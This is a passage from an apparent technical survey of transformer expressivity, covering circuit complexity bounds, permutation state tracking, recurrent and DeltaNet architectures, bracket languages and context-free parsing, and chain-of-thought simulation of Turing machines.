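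2. **Queries, keys, values and scores.** The vectors have a fixed number of entries, so each result needs a fixed number of multiplications and additions of short numbers. Lookup circuits do these too, and they also compute the exponential of each score.
3. **Sums over positions.** Softmax attention adds n exponentials, and n exponentials times values. This is the only step in which the number of terms grows with the input.
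4. **Division.** Each sum is below a polynomial in n, so it also has a constant times log n bits, and a lookup circuit can divide one sum by the other.
5. **The feed-forward part and layer normalisation.** Both work on one position at a time, so lookup circuits suffice.

For step 3, fixing some inputs of a majority gate at 0 or 1 turns it into a gate that tests whether at least t of its other inputs are 1. If each bit worth 2ᵇ is connected to this gate 2ᵇ times, the gate tests whether the sum of all the numbers is at least t. The circuit has one such gate for each possible total, then finds the highest t that passes, which is the sum. Because the numbers are short, polynomially many gates and wires are enough. For 1,000 numbers of 20 bits there are about a billion possible totals, so the circuit is enormous, but it is only a few gates deep.

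Each transformer layer thus adds a constant depth, so a transformer with a constant number of layers has constant total depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to procedures that run a transformer any constant number of times, because these are still constant-depth circuits.

If such a transformer could track five objects through lists of every length, TC0 would contain an NC1-complete problem and would therefore equal NC1. Transformers confined to AC0, such as those with unique hard attention, cannot do this whether or not TC0 equals NC1. If each 1 in a binary string means "swap objects 1 and 2" and each 0 means "do nothing", the final order gives the parity of the string, which no AC0 circuit family can compute.

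### The unproved condition and the results of autumn 2026

As of early December 2026, no one has proved that TC0 ≠ NC1. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, dated 18 November, calls it the standard conjecture. Göller and Manuel (2026), in *Rational Reductions and Regular Languages of Constant Circuit Complexity*, note that if the classes differ, some regular language is in NC1 but not in TC0. The word problem of S₅ would be such a language. Whether the classes differ is therefore equivalent to whether majority circuits of constant depth and polynomial size are unable to track five objects.

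Fixing most input bits at random works against AC0 but not against circuits with majority gates. It sets about half of the fixed bits to 0 and the rest to 1, which leaves a majority gate nearly balanced, so its output still depends on the free bits. Proving lower bounds for transformers directly may be no easier. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that lower bounds for encoders would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1, and they say this would be a technical breakthrough.

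Several famous questions in complexity theory were settled that autumn. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random bits add nothing to what a machine with logarithmic memory can decide. All three classes contain NC1, so the result does not affect the classes below it.

According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)² cannot compute certain counting functions. The algebraic theorem does not imply this counterpart, which would still concern deeper circuits than those of NC1.

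The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has more bearing on transformers, though on their running time. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying an AND of ORs with three variables each, takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0. The strong version was that for ORs of k variables, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as k grows. OpenAI's algorithm disproved both, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, because for every fixed k it runs in time

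2^O(n log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial.

Researchers had used the strong hypothesis to argue that no algorithm can compute attention over n tokens in much less than n² time. Such arguments use the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether any two of n vectors of 0s and 1s have dot product zero. Under the strong hypothesis, this takes nearly n² time once the vectors have substantially more than log n entries. Attention also takes dot products between all pairs of positions, so a fast enough algorithm for attention could solve this problem too. The lower bounds for attention can no longer be derived from the strong hypothesis. They may still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, and researchers can still derive them by assuming the bound for orthogonal vectors directly.

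The TC0 proof uses none of these hypotheses. How much the autumn's results should reduce confidence in the remaining conjectures is a matter of judgement. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

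### Recurrent networks that can and cannot swap

A classical recurrent network can track five objects through any number of swaps with fixed precision. It stores the current order and updates it with each swap. Training on long texts is slow, however, because each step must finish before the next can start.

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba make the recurrence linear to avoid the wait. In Mamba, each number h in the state follows a rule of the form

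hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the current input. Written out, the last state is a sum in which each b is multiplied by all the later a's. A TC0 circuit can compute such products and sums. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal therefore placed these models in TC0 too, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). A layer of this kind carries a state forward, but its multipliers are ordinary numbers, whose product is the same in any order. Permutations do not behave that way.

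The multipliers can instead be matrices. In DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, the state is a matrix S that changes by

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ,

where k is a vector of length 1, v is the content to write and β is the strength of the write. (Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1, so that it can forget.) The matrix in brackets multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. Its eigenvalues are thus 1 and 1 − β.

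If β can go up to 2, the second eigenvalue can be −1. With k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, β = 2 and v = 0, the matrix swaps the first two rows of the state and leaves the other three in place. With β = 1, it replaces both rows with their average, which erases the information about which was which. So negative eigenvalues allow one layer to make one swap per token. A permutation of five objects can require four swaps, and a variant called DeltaProduct applies several such matrices per token.

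*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares architectures by the kinds of variable update they can follow. It distinguishes four:

- setting a constant once (`let x = 4`)
- overwriting a variable with a given value (`x = 4`)
- changing a variable by reference to itself (`x = x + 5`, modulo some number)
- exchanging variables (`x, y = y, x`)

The kinds of update correspond to increasingly large classes of regular languages. Overwriting gives the star-free languages, updates of the third kind add counting modulo a number, and swaps among five or more variables give all regular languages.

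| Architecture | Precision | Updates it can track at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | fixed | constants |
| Softmax transformer | fixed except inside attention sums | constants and some overwriting |
| Transformer with average hard attention | about log n bits | all except exchanges, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | fixed | constants, overwriting and some counting; upper limit unknown |
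| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | fixed | all four |

For the third row, the paper builds a counter modulo any prime from eight attention layers. A stack of four counters, 32 layers in total, can track four objects through a list of swaps of any length, but no stack of counters can track five objects.

The fourth row depends on rounding. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot recognise the language of even-length strings of a's. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out the Gated DeltaNet constructed in the new paper, which recognises this language because it rounds its numbers.

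Hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid, from 2026, combine attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Attention lets the network look up earlier text without storing it all in the recurrent state. It adds no power for tasks like tracking swaps, because the recurrent layers can already simulate every finite automaton when their eigenvalues can go down to −1.

### More layers for longer lists

A transformer can also combine moves in pairs if its depth can grow. In the first layer, each position fetches the move just before it and combines the two. In the second layer, it fetches the result from two positions back, which covers two more moves, and in the third, from four positions back. After L layers, each position has the combined effect of the last 2ᴸ moves, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 moves.

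The feed-forward part can combine two permutations if each is written as a 5 × 5 table of 0s and 1s. Multiplying two tables requires 125 products of two bits, a and b. One hidden unit can compute each product as max(0, a + b − 1), so 125 hidden units suffice. The position vectors must let the attention heads find positions at the right distances. The same method works for any finite automaton. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers of logarithmic depth.

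In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues call a network a "shortcut" if it reproduces an automaton's result in far fewer steps than the automaton takes. They show that constant-depth shortcuts exist for solvable groups. Such a shortcut can be exact, like the counters for three and four objects, but according to Lee's summary of the work, trained transformers learn shortcuts that work at the training lengths and fail on longer inputs. For example, a network might count the swaps of two objects and memorise the answer for each count up to 40. It would be correct on lists of up to 40 swaps but have no answer for longer ones.

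Depth matters in practice as well. He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on random lists of 8 to 128 permutations from A₅. Networks that answered directly were accurate up to a certain length, beyond which they did no better than guessing (1 in 60). Networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists. Networks that wrote the running product after each permutation solved lists of every length.

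Random lists are a fair test because the problem's hardness is not confined to a few contrived inputs. One can insert a random permutation between each pair of neighbouring moves, merge it into the first and merge its inverse into the second. This turns any list into a random-looking one with the same product, so a method that was right on nearly all random lists could solve every list. A stronger result, which He and colleagues take from work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, is that if TC0 ≠ NC1, circuits in TC0 do at most negligibly better than guessing on long random lists from A₅.

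### What trained models track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents *StateBench*, a benchmark that tests all four kinds of update on matched problems. The paper trains networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tests them on sequences of up to 64,000.

| Network | Constants, overwriting and increments | Exchanges |
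|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position information | fails soon after 256 | does not fully learn even the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary positions | holds to about ten times the training length | does not fully learn even the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | correct throughout | correct up to 256, fails soon after |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | correct throughout | correct up to 256, holds to about ten times that |

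Hybrids behaved much like their recurrent parts. The ranking of the architectures fits the theory, but the lengths at which they failed do not follow from it. A Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can represent a solution for exchanges at every length, but it did not learn one in training. Transformers also lost track of constants on long sequences, even though suitable weights exist for every length. Networks that did learn exchanges failed more often on examples with more steps at which a changed value could alter the result. Training on the less sensitive examples first had almost no effect, apart from a weak benefit at training lengths for transformers with rotary positions.

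Models with general pretraining did worse than models trained directly on the task. On the benchmark, Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion parameters, and its hybrid counterpart both did no better than chance on sequences of exchanges of any length, even in the most favourable of six text formats. The hybrid failed although its architecture can represent the solution. Both models reached about 90% on overwriting. The same sequence was much harder when written as operations on named spreadsheet cells than as plain variable assignments.

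Four commercial models from September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) handled constants and overwriting well. On increments and exchanges, their accuracy fell to chance at some input length between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Models of this kind can write intermediate steps, so the limit on a single forward pass does not by itself explain these failures.

It doesn't explain failures on very short lists either. Lee gave permutations of five items to Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and asked for the state after two of them. Without visible reasoning, the model answered 3 of 100 correctly and typically copied the latest permutation as the new state. When it wrote out its steps, it got 96 of 100 right. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations, so the task is well within the capacity of a single forward pass.

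### Variables in code and pieces on a board

The four kinds of update explain why some programs are much easier to follow than others. After `x = 4`, earlier values of x no longer matter, and one attention head can fetch the last assignment. After `x = y`, the network needs the value y had at that moment, which may depend on an earlier line such as `y = z`, and so on back through the program. If each layer follows one link, a forty-layer network can follow forty links. The doubling method can follow far more, but the network has to learn it during training.

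Records of board games such as chess can differ in the same way. If a record names the piece and its new square, it gives that piece's position directly. But "g1 to f3" moves whatever stands on g1, so the reader must already know which piece is there.

Ordinary code contains both easy and hard cases. *StateBench* examined programs from CruxEval, a test of whether models can predict the output of short Python functions. For each program, it counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the output. The counts clustered around very few steps and nearly all steps. The programs in which nearly every step matters resemble increments and swaps.

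When the exact state matters, a program can track it while the model reads the text. Lee, of the company Attractor Dynamics, tested this on documents in which five people swap rooms 100, 300 or 1,000 times. The model only lists who swapped with whom, and an ordinary program combines the swaps using a 120 × 120 multiplication table. Each of the seven models tested at all three lengths solved all 15 documents this way. Only three of ten models solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone. Five documents per length are too few to rank the models, and the wording was so regular that a program using a simple text pattern instead of a model also solved them all.

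The program is exact only if the model reads every event correctly. The error from a misread swap persists, whereas a later assignment can overwrite a wrong value. In one of Lee's tests, a small model with a trained reading component misread event 278 of 43,687, and the recorded state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from that event to the end. Free text is harder to read. On 500 comments from software issue trackers, a reader built on a four-billion-parameter model got the recorded value right 68.8% of the time. A baseline that looked only at how often each value occurs managed 61.0%.

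## Matching brackets and parsing nested text

A machine can track the order of five objects with a fixed amount of memory, because there are only 120 possible orders. Brackets can nest to any depth, so no fixed amount of memory is enough to match them all. After `(((`, a recogniser has to record that three closing brackets are still needed. If there are several kinds of bracket, it also has to record which kind must close next.

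Dyck-1 is the language of balanced strings of one kind of bracket, such as `(()())`. Dyck-2 has two kinds, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A grammar can generate Dyck-2 by starting from the symbol X and replacing each X with nothing, `(X)X` or `[X]X`. Dyck-k works the same way with k kinds of bracket.

An automaton with a stack recognises `([])[]` as follows:

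| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | add it | `(` |
| `[` | add it | `( [` |
| `]` | remove `[`, same kind | `(` |
| `)` | remove `(`, same kind | empty |
| `[` | add it | `[` |
| `]` | remove `[`, same kind | empty: accept |

The automaton rejects `([)]` because the third symbol, `)`, removes a `[` from the stack, and the two brackets don't match. The nesting depth of a string is the greatest height the stack reaches, which is 2 for `([])[]`.

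English clauses nest much like brackets. In "the keys that the man holds are old", the pair "man … holds" sits inside the pair "keys … are".

### Why brackets stand for all context-free languages

Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be built from some Dyck language in two steps. The first step keeps only the balanced strings that also belong to some regular language. The second replaces each bracket with a fixed string, which may be empty.

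The strings of Dyck-1 in which all opening brackets come first turn into aⁿbⁿ when a replaces `(` and b replaces `)`. The same kind of strings in Dyck-2 turn into the even-length palindromes over a and b when a replaces both round brackets and b replaces both square ones. For example, `([])` becomes abba.

The second step can lose information. In `([])` the brackets show where the second half begins, but in `abba` nothing marks the middle. A transformer that recognises Dyck-2 therefore can't necessarily recognise every context-free language, because it may also have to work out which bracket each symbol stands for.

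### Counting, matching and rounding

Matching one kind of bracket takes only a counter that goes up at `(` and down at `)`. The string is balanced if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. A softmax transformer can do this in two layers. At each position in the first layer, an attention head with equal weights averages +1 for every `(` so far and −1 for every `)`, and the feed-forward network marks the position if the average is negative. The second layer checks that no position is marked and that the last average is zero.

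Counters are not enough to match two kinds of brackets. A separate counter for each kind would accept `([)]`, because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones, even though they are wrongly nested. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. One of them, C-RASP, is a small programming language that translates into softmax transformers and moves information between positions only by counting. C-RASP programs can recognise Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. But Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs can handle any number of kinds if the nesting depth has a fixed limit.

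A limit on nesting depth makes the problem much easier, because only finitely many stacks are possible. With two kinds of bracket and a depth of at most 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, so a finite automaton can recognise the language. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two transformer constructions for brackets with a depth limit.

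The first uses hard attention and D + 1 layers for depth D. In each of the first D layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its left and on its right. For the left side, position j gets the score j/n − m, where m is 1 if the bracket at j is already matched and 0 otherwise. Only unmatched positions score above zero, and the nearest of them scores highest. If an opening bracket attends to a closing one of the same kind, both count as matched from then on. If the kinds differ, the network records an error. On `([][])`, the two square pairs match in the first layer and the round pair in the second. The last layer checks that no error or unmatched bracket remains.

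The second construction uses softmax attention and needs two layers, regardless of the depth limit. The first layer computes the depth at every position. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the one that must close next. After `([]` the depth is 1, and the last opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so the only closing bracket allowed is `)`. This network stores about log k numbers per token, whereas a recurrent network of fixed precision needs memory proportional to D log k because it must store the whole stack.

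Both constructions use the position number i/n and about log n bits of precision, and the second also uses layer normalisation. The masked hard-attention networks of Yang and colleagues do not need position numbers, because they break ties between attention scores by choosing the nearest position that the mask allows.

Li and Cotterell proved that a transformer with a fixed number of bits and no position information cannot recognize even brackets nested only to depth 1, because the automaton for strings like `()()()` keeps returning to states it has left.

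| Type of transformer | Dyck-1, any depth | Dyck-2, limited depth | Dyck-2, any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked hard attention, no positions | no | yes | no |
| Hard attention, positions i/n, about log n bits | no | yes | no |
| Softmax, about log n bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Softmax, fixed bits, rounding inside sums, no positions | no | no | no |

Deployed models do not exactly match any of these rows. They have softmax attention and fixed precision, as in the last row, but most also have position information.

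### Parsing with any grammar

The context-free languages include all regular languages, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision cannot recognise every context-free language unless TC0 = NC1. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) work out how much extra computation is enough in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*. They let the network repeat a block of layers, and they append blank tokens, whose vectors serve as working space, to the input. The last two columns give the amounts for a string of 100 symbols, leaving out constant factors.

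| Grammar | Repetitions | Blank tokens | Repetitions, n = 100 | Blank tokens, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any context-free grammar | log n | n⁶ | 7 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| unambiguous | (log n)² | n³ | 44 | 1,000,000 |
| unambiguous and linear | log n | n² | 7 | 10,000 |

These figures are for networks that combine masked and unmasked heads. If every head attends only to earlier positions, as in a language model, the exponent of n in each figure increases by one.

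The n⁶ comes from how the network has to parse in parallel. It works with statements of the form "grammar symbol A can produce the input from position i to position j". If a grammar rule turns A into B followed by C, statements about B and C for two neighbouring stretches of input give a statement about A for the combined stretch. Building up from short stretches to long ones can take about n rounds, because the tree showing how the grammar produced the string may be one long chain.

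The method finishes in about log n rounds by cutting the tree near its middle. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves no piece larger than half the tree. The part above the cut is then missing a subtree, so it is described by a statement of the form "A can produce i to j, provided that B produces k to l". There are about n⁴ such statements, one for each choice of four positions. The right place to cut isn't known in advance, so the network tries about n² places for each statement, or about n⁶ combinations in total.

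A grammar is ambiguous if some string has more than one tree. For example, if an expression can be a number or one expression minus another, then 3 − 2 − 1 can mean (3 − 2) − 1 or 3 − (2 − 1). If the grammar is unambiguous, a method with fewer blank tokens works. It keeps a growing set of confirmed statements and, in each round, follows chains in which one statement would confirm the next. At most one chain connects any two statements, so the chains starting from a statement form a tree, which the network can evaluate in about log n repetitions. The method takes about log n rounds, or about (log n)² repetitions in total. It needs about n³ blank tokens because there are only about n² statements of the simple kind, each with about n links. In an ambiguous grammar, chains can split and meet again, so the tree method no longer applies.

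A single round is enough for a linear grammar, in which each rule produces at most one symbol that still has to be expanded. The usual grammars for aⁿbⁿ and palindromes are linear.

These theorems show that the stated numbers of blank tokens are enough, but not that ambiguous grammars need that many, so a better method could narrow the gap. Even the million tokens for an unambiguous grammar and an input of 100 symbols would not fit into a context window of 256,000 tokens.

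Jerad and colleagues also trained networks, using about n blank tokens where most of the theorems use far more. The table gives the best accuracy of five runs, in per cent.

| Language | Fixed depth | Repeated layers | Repeated layers and blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Dyck-1 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck-2 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True Boolean formulas, operator between its arguments | 80 | 78 | 81 |
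| True Boolean formulas, operator after its arguments | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain is on the last language, for which they had proved that about log n repetitions are enough without any blank tokens. But no network reached 95% even on aⁿbⁿ, which needs only a counter, so most of the remaining errors probably come from training.

If the grammar itself has a fixed number of levels and no recursion, a fixed number of layers is enough. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers whose depth grows in proportion to the number of levels. Such a grammar generates only finitely many sentences, so a network could also memorise them, but that could take exponentially many neurons. In the construction, the number of neurons grows with the square of the number of rules and in proportion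 to the number of possible tree shapes. If every node may have two or three children, for example, there are 2 shapes with one level of branching, 12 with two and 1,872 with three.

### Giving attention a stack

Another remedy is to build the stack into the network. Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, add a part to each layer that uses its attention weights to point at the token on top of a stack. At each position the network chooses among three operations:

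- **Add:** put all the weight on the current token.
- **Do nothing:** keep the previous weights.
- **Remove:** go back to the weights that held just before the current top token arrived.

Suppose the network adds a, b and c and then removes the top item. That item is c, added at step 3, so the weights return to those of step 2 and point at b. In practice the network mixes the three operations in learned proportions, which makes the mechanism trainable by gradient descent.

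Li and colleagues tested this on four tasks that an automaton with a stack can solve. The new transformer did much better than an ordinary one on two of them. It still struggled on the other two, which involve modular arithmetic and need counting that a stack doesn't supply.

In *Stack Attention*, DuSell and Chiang (2023) present two versions of the method. One imitates a nondeterministic stack automaton and can recognise every context-free language. They report strong results on a context-free language that is as hard to parse as any, and better modelling of natural language when the number of parameters is limited.

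The cost is speed, because each position's stack depends on the one before, as in a classical recurrent network.

### How deep and how long trained networks can go

Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on balanced strings of up to 256 bracket pairs. After every bracket, the network had to predict all the symbols that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every answer was right. This test is strict because small error rates add up over the 513 answers a 256-pair string requires. A language counted as solved at a given length if at least one run got 90% of strings right.

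One experiment trained and tested a four-layer network with rotary position information on strings of the same length. The other trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested them on up to 256 pairs. It covered 27 combinations of network size and position information, with five runs of each.

| Language | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
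|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | solved at every length | failed |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | solved at every length | failed |
| Dyck-1, any depth | solved up to 64 pairs | solved in one run of 135 |
| Dyck-2, any depth | solved up to 64 pairs | failed |

Without a depth limit, longer strings also tend to be deeper. A random balanced string of 32 pairs reaches a depth of about 9 on average, and one of 256 pairs reaches about 27. The only run that handled these longer, deeper strings used a start marker and no position vectors. This is consistent with the counting solution for Dyck-1, which needs no position information.

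The failures at limited depth are harder to reconcile with theory, because suitable weights exist. Yao and colleagues had found near-perfect accuracy on much longer strings with limited depth, but only when they gave the network each position as the single number i/n. With learned position vectors or with sines and cosines, their networks also failed on longer strings. The newer experiments tested nine kinds of position information, but not i/n. The final length isn't known while a model is writing text, so n would have to be a fixed maximum.

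Performance can also depend on whether the input begins with a start marker. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found that networks without a start marker failed completely on long Dyck-2 strings, while networks with one reached 58.82%. The marker may help by giving the network a token to attend to when no bracket is open. In the networks with a start marker, the attention patterns were compatible with a stack.

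### What probing finds inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on text from artificial grammars and probed for the grammar symbol behind each stretch of text. The training text did not include these symbols, but the networks' vectors encoded the facts that make up the correct parse tree, each of the form "symbol A produces the text from position i to position j". The attention patterns also linked positions as a parser would when combining these facts. Many parsing algorithms store and combine the same facts, so the probes could not show which algorithm, if any, the networks were running.

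Probing can also show where tracking fails. Li and Cotterell trained language models on three regular languages and tried to read the automaton's state from the models' vectors. For two languages within the predicted class, a linear probe could separate the states. For a third, outside the class, even a nonlinear probe could not fully separate them. Yet the best of these models predicted a valid next symbol 98.3% of the time, so high accuracy on single symbols is weak evidence that a model has learned the language.

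A successful probe shows that information is present in the vectors. Determining whether the network uses that information to choose the next token requires intervening on the vectors.

### Where human languages belong

Linguists have long used context-free grammars for syntax, but in 1985 Stuart Shieber argued that Swiss German goes beyond them. In a subordinate clause it can put all the nouns first and then all the verbs in the same order:

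*mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche*

Word for word, this is "we the children Hans the house let help paint", meaning "we let the children help Hans paint the house". The verb *lönd* ("let") requires the accusative *d'chind*, and *hälfe* ("help") requires the dative *em Hans*.

Shieber considered Swiss German clauses with any number of accusative nouns, then any number of dative nouns, then the verbs for each group in the same order. If a and b stand for the two kinds of noun and c and d for their verbs, these clauses have the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. A single stack cannot check that the counts match, because the b's lie on top of the a's when the c's have to be matched with the a's. Selecting sentences by a regular pattern and renaming their words always turns a context-free language into another context-free language. Here it turns Swiss German into aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, so Swiss German cannot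 be context-free.

The argument holds only if sentences can have any number of verbs. Yao and colleagues cite findings that clauses in real speech rarely nest more than three deep. With a fixed limit on the number of nouns and verbs, even a finite automaton could recognise Shieber's pattern. Even without that limit, the pattern is easier for a transformer than Dyck-2, because the transformer only has to check the order of the four letters and compare two pairs of counts.

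In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, and found that it learned English better. They were testing a claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans just as well as possible ones. Some of the altered versions shuffled the words at random. Others followed rules that no known human language uses, such as placing a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models trained on random shuffles did worst.

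Random shuffling destroys information that any learner would need to predict the next word, so the poor results on shuffled text are weak evidence of a human-like preference. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection and adds that models learned several other impossible languages easily. It concludes that language models are not adequate models of how people learn language. The rules based on counting words are a better test, because their output is just as predictable as English once a learner knows the rule. They are also formally simple, since a finite automaton can count a fixed number of words.

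*Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the experiment to many languages. The models showed some humanlike learning biases, but they did not consistently learn all real languages better than all impossible ones. We therefore can't yet use how easily a model learns a language to tell whether humans could learn it.

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) defends the approach on the practical ground that raising children on an impossible language would be unethical. It proposes training models on pairs of languages that differ in a single respect, starting with cases that linguists already agree on. The models' behaviour would count as evidence about disputed cases only if they got the agreed ones right.

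## Running an algorithm step by step in written reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but each token it writes and reads back gives it another forward pass. With enough tokens, it can carry out any algorithm. The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each state and symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

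### Adding 1 to 1011

A small machine adds 1 to a binary number much as people do on paper. It starts on the first digit in the state "seek" and moves right until it has passed the last digit. It then switches to the state "carry" and moves back left, changing each 1 to 0. When it reaches a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts.

| Step | State | Cell | Reads | Writes | Move | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
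| 1 | seek | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| 2 | seek | 2 | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| 3 | seek | 3 | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| 4 | seek | 4 | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| 5 | seek | 5 | blank | blank | left | carry |
| 6 | carry | 4 | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| 7 | carry | 3 | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| 8 | carry | 2 | 0 | 1 | stay | halt |

A transformer can run this machine by writing one token per step. The token holds only the last three columns, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different tokens are enough for inputs of any length. No token names the cell or copies the tape. To write the eighth token, the transformer has to work out what is under the head:

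1. It adds up the moves so far. Four moves right and three left put the head one cell to the right of its start, on cell 2.
2. It finds the last step at which the head was on cell 2, which is step 2.
3. It reads the symbol that step 2 wrote, a 0.
4. It takes the current state, "carry", from the latest token and applies the rule for "carry" and 0: write 1, stay and halt.

If the head has never been on the cell, the transformer reads the symbol from the input, or treats the cell as blank if it lies beyond the input, as at step 5. It can read off the result in the same way. The last symbols written on cells 1 to 4, at steps 1, 8, 7 and 6, spell 1100.

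Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build a transformer that does this for any Turing machine. The hard part is comparing head positions, because attention computes averages instead of sums. Counting a move right as +1 and a move left as −1, the seven moves before step 8 average 1/7, while the single move before step 2 averages 1. Both describe the same cell. Layer normalisation can remove the denominators, because it rescales every vector to a standard length. Merrill and Sabharwal apply it to a vector built from two numbers x and y:

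φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

If the head is h cells from its start after i moves, the network computes φ(h/i, 1/i), which equals φ(h, 1) for every i. Steps 8 and 2 therefore give the same vector, φ(1/7, 1/7) = φ(1, 1) = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and smaller otherwise (0.95 for cells 2 and 3). Hard attention therefore finds the matching steps, and a small bonus for later positions makes it select the most recent one.

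The proof assumes average hard attention and a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the total text length. Layer normalisation must work on a chosen part of a vector and have no constant ε in the denominator. The mask must exclude the current position, which would otherwise match itself.

### What a given number of steps buys

What a transformer can compute depends on how the number of tokens it may write grows with the input length n. The table combines the results of Merrill and Sabharwal with those in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

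| Tokens written | What the transformer can recognise | Attention and precision |
|---|---|---|
| about log n | only languages in AC0 | softmax, fixed bits |
| about log n | only languages in TC0 | softmax, about log n bits |
| about n | at least everything a Turing machine does in linear time; at most the context-sensitive languages | average hard, about log n bits |
| any polynomial in n | exactly P | average hard, about log n bits |
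| no limit | everything a Turing machine can | average hard, arbitrary precision |

These upper limits for about log n tokens are the same as for a single forward pass, because a circuit can try every possible chain of tokens in parallel. For each chain, the circuit checks all the tokens at once against those the network would have written, and it keeps the answer from the one chain that passes. With two kinds of token, 20 steps give 2²⁰ chains, about a million. The number of chains is polynomial in n if the number of steps is proportional to log n, but n steps would give 2ⁿ chains, too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

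A transformer can recognize any regular language with a number of reasoning tokens linear in the input length, by writing the automaton's state after each symbol. This includes the language of move sequences that return five objects to their original places. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a linear number of tokens isn't enough for every context-free language unless some algorithm can parse them all in roughly quadratic time, which would be faster than any algorithm known when they wrote.

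With polynomially long chains, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The simulation above shows that they can solve every problem in P. They can solve no others because an ordinary program can run the transformer in polynomial time. With t written tokens, attention compares about (n + t)² pairs of positions, which is polynomial if t is. But P allows algorithms that take n¹⁰ steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable.

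### Softmax attention and small numbers

Deployed models use softmax attention, and the scores in this construction are very close together. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 steps from the start, the dot product is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³, so softmax would blend the symbols on the two cells. Multiplying the scores by a large factor would separate them, but the factor has to grow with the length of the text. Rounding causes trouble much closer to the start, because standard 32-bit numbers can't separate the scores of neighbouring cells beyond roughly the first sixty.

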